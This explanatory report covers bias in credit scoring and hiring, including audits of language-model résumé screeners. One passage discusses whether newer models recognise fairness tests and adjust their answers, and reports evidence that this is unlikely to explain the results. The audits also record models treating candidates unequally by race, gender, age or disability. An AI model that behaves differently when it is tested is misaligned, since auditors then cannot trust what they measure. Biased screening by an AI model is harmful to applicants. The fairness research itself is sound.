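The credit limit records an earlier bank's decision. If that bank gave women lower limits than equally reliable men, a new lender that uses the limit as an input inherits the difference. Without the earlier bank's records, the new lender can't tell whether a woman's limit reflects her finances or how the earlier bank treated her.

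### When a price has little to do with risk

More accurate predictions of default can't correct price differences that don't come from default risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, looked for such differences in American mortgages backed by government-sponsored enterprises or insured by the Federal Housing Administration. With these mortgages, someone other than the lender bears most or all of the loss from a default, so the lender has much less reason to charge one borrower more than another for credit risk.

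Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that the difference cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

Automation did not reliably remove disparities in mortgage lending. Fintech lenders rely heavily on online applications and algorithms, but their disparities on mortgages backed by the government-sponsored enterprises were similar to those at other lenders. Their disparities were smaller than other lenders' on FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing loans in 2018 and 2019.

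One possible explanation is that lenders charge more where customers are less likely to compare offers. A pricing model could use postal codes to find those customers, much as Princeton Review's prices varied by location. If so, the price gap would remain even if the lender had perfect information about every borrower's savings. To close it, the lender would have to change what the model maximises.

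### Why credit scores are less accurate for some borrowers

The quality of the lender's information matters more directly for approvals. Blattner and Nelson studied this using anonymised credit records for 50 million Americans from the credit bureau TransUnion, from 2009 to 2017. They linked these records to property deeds, data about the lenders and a marketing database of names and addresses. They inferred race from names and addresses and combined all racial and ethnic minorities into one group. They counted people as low-income if their estimated income was in the bottom quarter of the sample.

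They examined the VantageScore 3.0 credit score. As a stand-in for mortgage default, they checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on their file.

| Applicants | AUC of the credit score |
|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 |
| Minority | 0.805 |
| Higher-income | 0.868 |
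| Low-income | 0.787 |

Given one minority applicant who defaulted and one who didn't, the score ranks them correctly about 81 times in 100, compared with 86 for non-minority applicants. This measure, the AUC, was 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for low-income applicants. Wrong guesses about race could affect the comparison by race, so Blattner and Nelson repeated it for approved borrowers whose race they could take from mortgage disclosure data. The gap was slightly smaller. They had expected this because the score's accuracy differs less between the groups among approved borrowers than among all applicants.

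A noisy score can look biased even if it is right on average. Suppose random errors at a credit bureau push some people's scores up and others' down. People with very low scores are then more likely to have been unlucky, and people with very high scores are more likely to have been lucky. Default rates therefore rise less steeply as scores fall. Blattner and Nelson found this flatter pattern among minority and low-income applicants. Their simulations produced similar differences between groups whose true risks differed, even without any systematic error against either group.

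#### Testing the formula

Blattner and Nelson tested two possible reasons why accuracy was lower for minority applicants. One was underrepresentation, since minority applicants made up 22.9% of the sample. The other was that a single formula fit minority applicants badly because default had different causes in each group. Blattner and Nelson trained three models of their own on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using a logistic regression with 35 inputs and a random forest and an XGBoost model with 219 inputs each.

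The researchers first trained separate models for each group, then a shared model that gave the groups equal weight. Neither change had much effect on the accuracy gap. The separate models used similar inputs in similar ways, which suggests that the same facts predict default in both groups. This agrees with the planted-fault experiments on tabular data, where removing most of a group's records often did little harm.

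Separate models for minority applicants did not improve on either the machine-learning models or the simpler logistic regression. The machine-learning models predicted minority status better than the logistic regression did, so they may already have captured group membership, leaving separate models with nothing to add. That explanation fits the logistic regression less well. A lender would therefore probably gain little from paying for more records like those it already has, or for a separate model for minority applicants.

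#### Testing the files

The contents of people's credit files made a larger difference. The score's AUC was 0.72 among applicants whose files listed only one or two accounts and 0.85 among those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

Past default also made future default harder to predict. The AUC was 0.82 for people with no record of default and 0.72 for those who had once fallen at least 90 days behind. The latter group was again about twice as common among minority applicants. A file showing a serious default contains plenty of information, but it is less useful for distinguishing people who will default again from those who have recovered.

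To measure how much these differences mattered, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types, based on the number of accounts, the length of the history, whether there was a mortgage and how serious any past default had been. They then estimated how large the accuracy gap between groups would be if the score worked equally well for everyone with the same type of file and only the mix of files differed. The mix of files accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 gap in AUC for minority applicants, or 46%, and for 53% of the gap for low-income applicants.

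The calculation is approximate because the AUC for a whole group is not an average of the AUCs for its parts. It also compares different people. Someone with twelve accounts may have a steadier job than someone with two, so adding ten accounts to the second person's file might not make that person as predictable as the first.

The rest of the gap was mainly among people with clean files, for whom a lender has to predict the first default. Blattner and Nelson tested whether payday loans missing from the files could explain it, since payday lenders often don't report to the main credit bureaus. They added records from a specialist bureau, but the gap did not narrow. This may be because payday borrowers' financial trouble often shows in the main bureaus' files already. Earlier research they cite found that the average payday-loan applicant is already behind on more than half of their ordinary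 debts.

Unstable income is a more plausible explanation. Previous studies found that recessions affect the earnings of minority and low-income workers more than those of other workers. Someone can pay every bill for years and then default after losing a job. Blattner and Nelson found that minority and low-income applicants with clean files were more likely than others to default for the first time. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Lenders may be unable to predict some defaults from any record they could collect at the time of the application.

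### What equally accurate scores would change

A difference in AUC doesn't show how many people lose loans because of it. Blattner and Nelson therefore built a model of a mortgage lender that sees a credit score and one other signal, which stands for everything else it knows, such as the size of the loan relative to the house. Each signal equals the applicant's true risk plus random noise. The lender combines them as follows:

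estimated risk = (h₁ × s₁ + h₂ × s₂ + h₀ × μ) / (h₁ + h₂ + h₀)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two signals, μ is the average risk in the applicant's group, and each h is a weight. Less noisy signals get more weight, and the group average gets more weight when people in the group are more alike.

The noisier a credit score is, the more the lender relies on the average for the applicant's group. Suppose creditworthiness runs from 0 to 100, the lender accepts people it estimates at 60 or above, and an applicant with a score of 70 belongs to a group with an average of 50. If the lender gives her score 80% of the weight and the group average 20%, its estimate is 66, and she gets the loan. If the score is noisier and the lender gives it only 40%, the estimate is 58, and the lender refuses her even though her finances are the same.

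Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants. To get this figure, they needed evidence about how risky it was to lend to people whom banks nearly refused.

#### Using bank examinations

Banks make more loans shortly before regulators examine them under the Community Reinvestment Act. Blattner and Nelson compared banks that were about to be examined with other banks in the same area at the same time. Dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans gives the default rate among the extra borrowers, which was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others.

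These rates are close, so the comparison shows no sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter risk standard. If they had, minority borrowers who were only just accepted should have defaulted less often than other borrowers who were only just accepted. This finding concerns refinancing loans in poorer areas and does not cover the interest rates that Bartlett and colleagues studied.

Within each group, the extra borrowers defaulted more often than the average borrower, by 1 to 6 percentage points. That difference indicates how much lenders know in total. To find how much of that knowledge came from the credit score, Blattner and Nelson measured how closely scores tracked later defaults.

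The method depends on several assumptions. One is that an examination affects lending only by making the bank more lenient. If demand for loans at the bank rose at the same time, the extra borrowers would be people it would have accepted anyway. Examinations follow a fixed schedule, every two or five years depending on the bank's size, which makes such a coincidence less likely. Another assumption is that an examination never causes a bank to refuse anyone it would otherwise have accepted. Blattner and Nelson studied refinancing partly because those borrowers have fewer types of loan to switch between, which makes this second assumption easier to defend.

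The evidence is weaker for low-income applicants because examinations had a less clear effect on lending to them. The F-statistic was 6.1, below the 10 that researchers often want. The model also assumes that true risk and noise both follow bell-shaped distributions, and that lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is. A real lender may not know this, and US law would generally forbid it from using race to estimate the noise.

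#### The simulated approvals

In the simulation, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. When Blattner and Nelson made credit scores equally precise for both groups, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from people the lender had refused but would have accepted if it had known their true risk.

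The approval rate for low-income applicants rose much less, by only 0.8 points, because better scores also revealed applicants whom lenders had been accepting by mistake. The paper's abstract reports that equal precision can cut disparities in approval "by approximately half", but the gap in approval rates narrowed that much only for minority applicants.

The simulation left the groups' true risks unchanged. Minority applicants had higher average risk, and more precise scores would not change that. Likewise, in the savings example, the lender still refused more of group B once it knew everyone's savings.

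In this study, differences in credit files account for about half of the accuracy gap, and removing the entire accuracy gap would close about half of the approval gap for minority applicants. These estimates measure different things, so it would be a mistake to combine them. Filling in sparse files could probably achieve only part of the 8-point increase, since some of the accuracy gap seems to come from unstable incomes. The study did not simulate filling in those files, so the size of that part is unknown.

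### Adding records that credit bureaus lack

Some people have too little credit history to receive a score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, has estimated that they make up 11% of American consumers and are concentrated among young, low-income and minority people. Lenders need other evidence to assess them and people with thin files.

When Blattner and Nelson removed everything except the credit score from their simulation, mistaken refusals rose more for minority and low-income applicants than for others. This suggests that other information mortgage lenders already collect, such as debts relative to income, partly makes up for noisy scores. The failed test with payday loans shows that a new source helps only if it adds something the existing file doesn't contain.

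Bank-account records are promising for this reason. They can show how much an applicant keeps in reserve, whether wages arrive regularly and whether the balance often reaches zero before payday. A lender could see unstable income before it led to a first missed payment, the kind of default that credit files predict least evenly across groups. Blattner and Nelson mention cash-flow data as a possible remedy but do not test it.

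The same records can also contain proxies for religion, sex or national origin, such as payments to a church, a women's clinic or relatives abroad. A lender can reduce this problem by keeping summary figures, such as the lowest balance each month, and discarding the names of the people and businesses paid. These figures would still correlate with race if wealth does, but they would be much more directly related to why people default.

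Rent payment records could help people who have always paid on time but never borrowed. They add less information about group membership than a full list of transactions, although the landlord's name or the property's address could identify the neighbourhood. They will not help everyone, because they also show late payments. If only some landlords report payments, the other tenants' files stay as thin as before.

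Education data are more likely to add proxies for a group, because the name of a historically Black college or a women's college is strong evidence of an applicant's race or sex. Such data might still predict repayment for a legitimate reason, for example because graduates in some subjects earn more.

In the savings example, suppose the lender doesn't know about savings but uses each applicant's old school as well as their postal area. As before, 80% of B and 20% of A attended a particular school. Within each group, neither school nor area is related to savings. The new model estimates the risk at 13.6% for people from the South who attended that school, 11% for people with only one of the two characteristics and 8.4% for those with neither.

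With a cutoff of 10%, the lender now accepts only people with neither. Its loans to A fall from 800 to 640, and its loans to B fall from 200 to 40. The default rate among its borrowers falls from 9.2% to 8.4%, so the model with the new column would look better on an accuracy test. But the column only improves the lender's guess at group membership. If the lender had added savings instead, it would have had more borrowers, a default rate of 5% and 400 loans to members of B.

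A lender can detect this by checking whether the school still predicts default among applicants of the same race. This requires knowing or estimating their race, and an estimate based on addresses brings back the distortions that Xin and colleagues found. School-based variables can also create legal trouble, as they did for the student lender Earnest, which reached a settlement.

#### Upstart's reported results

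The lending marketplace Upstart uses education and employment data alongside credit records. In 2019 the CFPB published results that Upstart had supplied, comparing its model with a more traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested.

These are the company's figures, and they suggest a lender can use more data without lowering approvals for any of those groups as a whole. They don't show that the gap between groups narrowed. Suppose the traditional model accepts 40% of one group and 20% of another, and approvals rise by 27% in both. The new rates are 51% and 25%, so the adverse impact ratio is still 0.5 and the difference has grown from 20 points to 25. Even if approvals rose by 29% in the second group and 23% in the first, the ratio would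 reach only 0.52.

Upstart's comparison also changed both the algorithm and the data. Fuster and colleagues' results show that a new algorithm can change who looks risky even when the inputs stay the same. To find out what the education data contributed, Upstart would have to train the same type of model with and without them, then compare approvals and defaults in each group.

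## Tests of résumé screeners with matched applications

Outsiders can't rerun Upstart's comparison because they don't have its model or its applicants. Hiring decisions are easier for them to test because researchers can write the applications. In a *correspondence test*, researchers send employers equivalent applications that differ in one cue, such as a name more common among Black or white Americans. They then measure the callback gap, which is the difference between the two groups' chances of hearing back. If they assign the names at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

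### What human recruiters did

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. About 6.5% of the résumés with distinctively Black names got a callback. The callback rate for résumés with distinctively white names was 50% higher, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

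Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the gap as 1.6 points after allowing for differences between employers and occupations.

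*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) draws its human benchmarks from decades of matched-application tests. In those tests, employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white candidates, disabled candidates 41% fewer than candidates without disabilities, and women 4% more than men.

Researchers can't send a recruiter the same résumé under two names without revealing the test, so they have to vary the applications or compare across employers. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a test covering 9,220 job openings, some openings received no application with a Black-sounding name. Researchers can, however, give the same résumé under both names to a language model that retains nothing from earlier requests.

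### Fourteen language models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues used the design of Kline, Rose and Walters to test fourteen language models released between 2023 and 2026. Unlike the recruiting model that Amazon abandoned, these models were not trained on a single employer's records.

The researchers took 6,006 entry-level US job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They gave it the company, job title, location and date of the posting, but no list of requirements.

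Only pairs with two different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. A second test compared men and women in 48,048 pairs per model. In the table, "none" means the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

| Model | Accepted in race test | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
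|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | none | none |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | none | 0.53 for women |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | none | 0.68 for women |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | none | 5.80 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 0.37 for Black names | none |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 0.40 for Black names | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
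| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.70 for Black names | 0.41 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1.04 for Black names | 0.63 for women |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names or men. The race gaps for Gemini and Grok and the gender gap for Gemma are weak evidence, because they are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

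Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6-point gap for human employers. In relative terms, though, the model's gap is much smaller. It accepted about 92% of applications with white names and 90% of those with Black names, an adverse impact ratio of 0.98, compared with about 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's test. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which has the largest race gap, has a ratio of 0.93, well above the four-fifths (0.8) mark.

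GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same kind of profile. The paper does not explain this gap, which is far larger than any difference produced by changing candidates' names.

### Tested and untested explanations

Gao and colleagues suggest that the early model may have reproduced preferences in its training text. In their account, post-training, in which developers teach a model how to behave, then pushed later models the other way and eventually towards neutrality. This is conjecture, because their audit compares only finished models. One 2023 model is also weak evidence about its whole generation. GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, does not fit a move towards neutrality, because it has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

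Wang and colleagues tested the effect of post-training by comparing ten models before and after it, using profiles that stated each candidate's race, sex and disability status. Across all the post-trained models in their study, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than others. In the ten models compared before and after, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty two and a half times as large.

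This is good evidence that post-training matters, but the group effects may have grown partly because the models started using the profiles. Before post-training, the models hardly responded to anything in a profile, including qualifications, and a model that chooses almost at random can't show much preference for any group. Post-training also raised the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%.

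The reason disabled candidates fare worse is less certain. Wang and colleagues examined the safety portion of the post-training data for Olmo 3, an open model. Material supporting disabled people's equal standing was 34% less common than similar material about gender and 40% less common than similar material about race. This gap is consistent with the results, but they did not retrain the model on a different mix, so the data's role remains a hypothesis.

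Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found a similar effect for age. They compared ten models before and after post-training, using graduation year to signal age. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back candidates over 45, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. In Olmo 3, it arose when developers trained the model on example answers. The same stage brought the largest improvement in choosing candidates by their qualifications, so an employer who went back to the earlier version to avoid the age effect would lose much of what made the model useful.

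Another possibility is that newer models detect bias tests and adjust their answers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models sets of four applications, identical except for names suggesting four different races. The models ranked all four equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases.

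But the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and labelled those sets as bias tests equally often. The ties may therefore only mean that the applications were the same. When the researchers hid the racial comparison among candidates of varying quality, the models identified it as a fairness test without being prompted in only 2% of cases, and there was still no significant racial gap. Recognition of the test is therefore unlikely to fully explain the lack of a gap.

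### Where the audits disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference by name in any of 36 planned comparisons, which covered ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap was 0.2 points against Black names, which was within the margin of error. One of their five models was Qwen3.5-397B, which had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' audit. The two results may be compatible, because an average over five models can hide a gap in one.

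#### The task

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a model's gender bias depends on the task. For each of 120 résumés, they asked the same models how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the candidate and what to pay. Women were 14% more likely to get the job than men with identical résumés, yet most of the models offered them less money. The pay gap averaged under three cents on the dollar across all industries.

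Although the paper appeared in April 2026, its models are from the era of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Most of them favoured women for hiring, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men in Gao and colleagues' test. Models therefore did not simply shift from favouring men to favouring women as newer ones came out.

Some screeners write a summary for the recruiter instead of making a decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tests such screeners by changing only the applicant's name, using 320 first names that represent eight combinations of race and gender. A difference in the summaries could matter because the recruiter may read the summary instead of the résumé.

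#### The cue

Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The male and female versions differed in names, titles, pronouns and wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

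The researchers swapped the wording and the name line on 300 résumés to test their effects separately in four models. The male-coded wording raised the salary in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models for the ordinary role, but in only one for the senior role.

This resolves at least one apparent conflict. GPT-4o-mini favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' audit but gave higher salaries to the male versions in Keita and colleagues' audit. When the wording was held fixed, the male name line no longer raised GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates. It still raised DeepSeek's by 1.5% in the ordinary role, although DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews. The difference between choosing interviewees and estimating salaries is a more likely explanation for DeepSeek's results than the wording, unless the two audits used versions of DeepSeek that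 behave differently.

Race gaps in salary varied much more between models. Of 30 comparisons per model in the ordinary role, 19 were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. The versions meant to look white were a poor signal of race, because models identified them as white only 8% of the time.

#### The choice of format

Forcing a model to choose between two candidates can create a gap in selection rates that has little to do with either candidate. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine open-weight models to compare résumés with different cultural cues. When the prompt forbade ties, the models usually picked whichever résumé came first, and the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, which would look like severe adverse impact. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models returned a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent impact vanished. An employer with one interview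 slot still has to break such ties, and doing so at random would be safer than letting the model choose.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found an order effect in the opposite direction. All four models picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate came second, and two models picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. An employer can reduce this problem by running each comparison in both orders or scoring candidates separately.

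When models scored résumés separately, names rarely affected the scores. Roy and colleagues found no significant difference between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames. For names associated with different US ethnic groups and genders, the results depended on the model. All four models scored the same résumés, but three showed no significant differences, while Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. In one case, it gave an orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names.

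#### The job advert

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, kept the candidates' qualifications the same and changed the job advert. They had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate, and the prompt stated the candidate's race or gender. For adverts with words such as "competitive", women scored 6.72, slightly below men's 6.85. For adverts with words such as "collaborative", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11. The job titles also differed between these adverts, but much of the change in women's scores remained when the prompt included only the job descriptions.

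Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" in job adverts lowered Black candidates' average score from 8.45 to 6.25 and white candidates' from 7.16 to 6.16. White candidates had the lowest average with or without them, so the phrases mostly removed an advantage that non-white candidates had, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the effect a penalty for non-white candidates. The models were also suggesting jobs to candidates rather than screening applicants for one job.

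Most of these audits changed several things at once, so comparing their main results does little to explain why they differ. Comparisons within a single audit are more informative and show that the task, the cue, the job advert and the model can each change the result. The evidence that the model's age matters is weaker.

### Clubs, languages, dates and colleges

Removing the name from a résumé leaves many other clues to the applicant's background. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (*Small Changes, Big Impact*, 2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. Models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly without seeing any names. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and gender from activities and hobbies.

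An employer could respond by deleting the languages. To test how much that would help, Chen and Xiao gave every résumé the same language entry and varied only the prose about interests and community work. Models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They always identified it from explicit cues, but their success with faint ones ranged from 9% to 69%. This is the redundant encoding that Barocas and Selbst described, but it is harder to delete here because the cues are spread through ordinary sentences.

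The two studies reached different conclusions about whether such cues change decisions. Across the 18 models that Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested, résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men tended to rank highest, and those associated with Malay and Indian women lowest. Chen and Xiao found that any common ethnic effect on the score was below 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao used Australian résumés and different cues, so both results may be right.

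Some of the cues that Tan, Khoo and colleagues used could also be relevant to a job. Membership in a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest as well as gender. They therefore ran a further test of four models in which they changed only the applicant's stated language and used jobs that required no particular language. Every model still selected the version associated with Chinese applicants most often.

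Awards and memberships pose the same difficulty. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) signals race and gender by adding an award or a role in an organisation relevant to the candidate's profession. Researchers can change a name without changing the candidate's qualifications, but an award may itself be a qualification.

Evidence on other common proxies is patchy:

- *Graduation dates* clearly affected callbacks in Bone and colleagues' test. Deleting them would help only if the rest of the work history did not reveal the applicant's age.
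- *Colleges* still matter to recent models, according to a 2025 study by Iso and colleagues that Tan, Khoo and colleagues cite. It found less bias by stated race and gender than before, but significant bias related to educational background.
- *Addresses* hardly feature. Vohra and Ravikiran varied the neighbourhood, but only among matched neighbourhoods, so their ties don't show how a model would treat a poor district and a rich one.
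- *Career gaps* were not a test variable in any of these 2026 audits.

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a profile omits work experience. Post-training introduced an extra penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates when this information was missing, much as Blattner and Nelson's simulated lender relied more on group averages when credit scores were noisy. Asking every applicant for a fuller work history might therefore reduce some unequal treatment, but it would not remove all of it, because the models also weighted the same qualifications differently for different groups.

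### Why equal treatment of names doesn't clear the proxies

A matched test changes only the name on a résumé, so it can miss proxies in the rest of the résumé. Suppose a screener ignores names but rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year, and 10% of the men and 30% of the women who actually apply have such a gap. The matched test would find no difference between male and female names, even though the gap rule rejects women at three times the rate of men.

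If researchers submit the same résumé under a man's name and then a woman's, the screener makes the same decision both times, so the callback gap is zero. But among real applicants, it accepts 90% of the men and 70% of the women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.78. The lender that knew only applicants' postal areas would pass a similar test, because it did not know which group any applicant belonged to.

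A better test would change the career gap itself. If that change leads the screener to reject the candidate, the researchers know that the gap matters, but not whether people with gaps do the job less well. To find out, the employer needs evidence of job performance that includes people with gaps whom it would normally reject.

### Attempts to correct the model by prompt

Telling a model to be fair is the easiest correction, but it is unreliable. Gerszberg and colleagues tested an instruction to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion and, separately, a request that the models explain their answers. Neither consistently reduced the differences between genders, though the request for explanations made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

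Tan, Khoo and colleagues also asked for a short explanation before each decision. In direct comparisons, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall trend.

Keita and colleagues' prompt described a senior expert with "formal ethics or fairness training", but all five models still gave the male versions higher salaries. Telling the models to consider only the name usually widened the gap. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. The remaining gaps reached 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, much larger than the race gaps Gao and colleagues found with a very short prompt. An employer therefore needs to test the exact prompt it will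 use, including its own job descriptions and company information.

### What matched applications leave out

Researchers choose which applications to write, so their results don't describe the people who actually apply. If an advert discourages older people from applying, for example, the screener could treat every application equally and the employer would still interview few older people. Researchers also learn little about how a screener treats applicants with unusual careers if they test it with invented graduates.

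An employer's cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in interviews. Suppose 40 equally good applicants, half from each of two groups, would all score 85 out of 100, and the recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring résumés. If the model adds one point for one group, all 20 résumés will come from that group. If the recruiter instead reads every résumé that scores above 80, all 40 are read with or without the extra point.

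A yes-or-no answer can also hide differences. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3 lowered its score from 72 to 59.5 but still recommended the candidate every time. If a model accepts nearly everyone, its decisions will show little bias, but it will also screen out few unqualified candidates.

Testing one model at a time also misses what happens if many employers use similar ones. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, the share of candidates every model rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. It ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age. The main reason the models agreed more is probably that they had become better at judging qualifications, but a candidate they all undervalue has fewer places left to apply.

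None of these tests can show whether the people a screener ranks highest would do the job best, because the applicants are invented. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to compare some of the résumés from their test, and about 80% of the experts' judgements agreed with the intended order. This is evidence that the stronger résumés looked stronger to people in the field, but those people may be wrong about who will perform well.

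## Employers' records and field trials of hiring algorithms

Employers' records show who got an interview, who got the job and sometimes how well the people hired did it. Tests with invented applicants can't provide this information. Employers seldom publish these records, and the best-known case, at Amazon, became public only through a news report.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting model

In 2014 Amazon began building programs to pick out the best job applicants. Dastin (2018) cited five anonymous people familiar with the work in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. They said a team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location. Each model covered some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

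Amazon trained an experimental hiring model on résumés from ten years of applications, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the model's ratings for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The model lowered a résumé's score for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and for a degree from either of two women's colleges. It raised the score for verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming languages.

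Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but Dastin's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. Finding every verb that men use slightly more often is much harder than deleting "women's" from a list of 50,000 terms. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Bias may not have been the main reason, because the models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and their results looked almost random.

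The shortage of women in Amazon's records doesn't by itself explain why its models penalized the word "women's", although that is the usual explanation. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each. Those records would give a model trained to predict who got hired no basis for marking down the word, because applicants who used it were hired at the same rate as everyone else. The penalty makes more sense if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, or if the models scored applicants by how closely they resembled earlier ones.

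Dastin did not report what label the models used, how large the penalties were or how many women they affected. Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case shows that ordinary words can act as proxies for sex, but nobody outside Amazon can tell whether more résumés from women would have helped.

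### Choosing applicants in order to learn about them

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses 88,666 applications made to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires.

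The researchers wanted to predict whether an applicant would get and accept a job if interviewed. They could train only on the 2,617 applicants the company had interviewed, out of 48,719 in 2016 and 2017. Some developers avoid this shortage by predicting the recruiter's decision instead, or by counting everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure, but both methods make the recruiter's opinion part of the label.

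Their first model was a logistic regression that ignores inputs of little use. It chose the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired, and its AUC was only 0.64. The second model started from the same estimate but added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity

Unfamiliarity is high for applicants whose characteristics are rare among past interviewees. If the model has only one yes-or-no input, the formula is

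unfamiliarity = |x − m| / √S

where x is 1 for people with the characteristic and 0 for everyone else, m is the share of past interviewees who have it, and S is the sum of (x − m)² over all of them.

Suppose a company has interviewed 2,500 people, 100 of them former teachers. It hired 12% of the former teachers and 20% of the others. For a former teacher, x − m is 0.96 and S is 96, so the unfamiliarity is 0.098 and the bonus is 19.2 points.

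| Applicant | Interviewed so far | Estimated chance | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former teacher, at the start | 100 | 12% | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| Other, at the start | 2,400 | 20% | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| Former teacher, after 300 more interviews | 400 | 12% | 9.1 | 21.1 |
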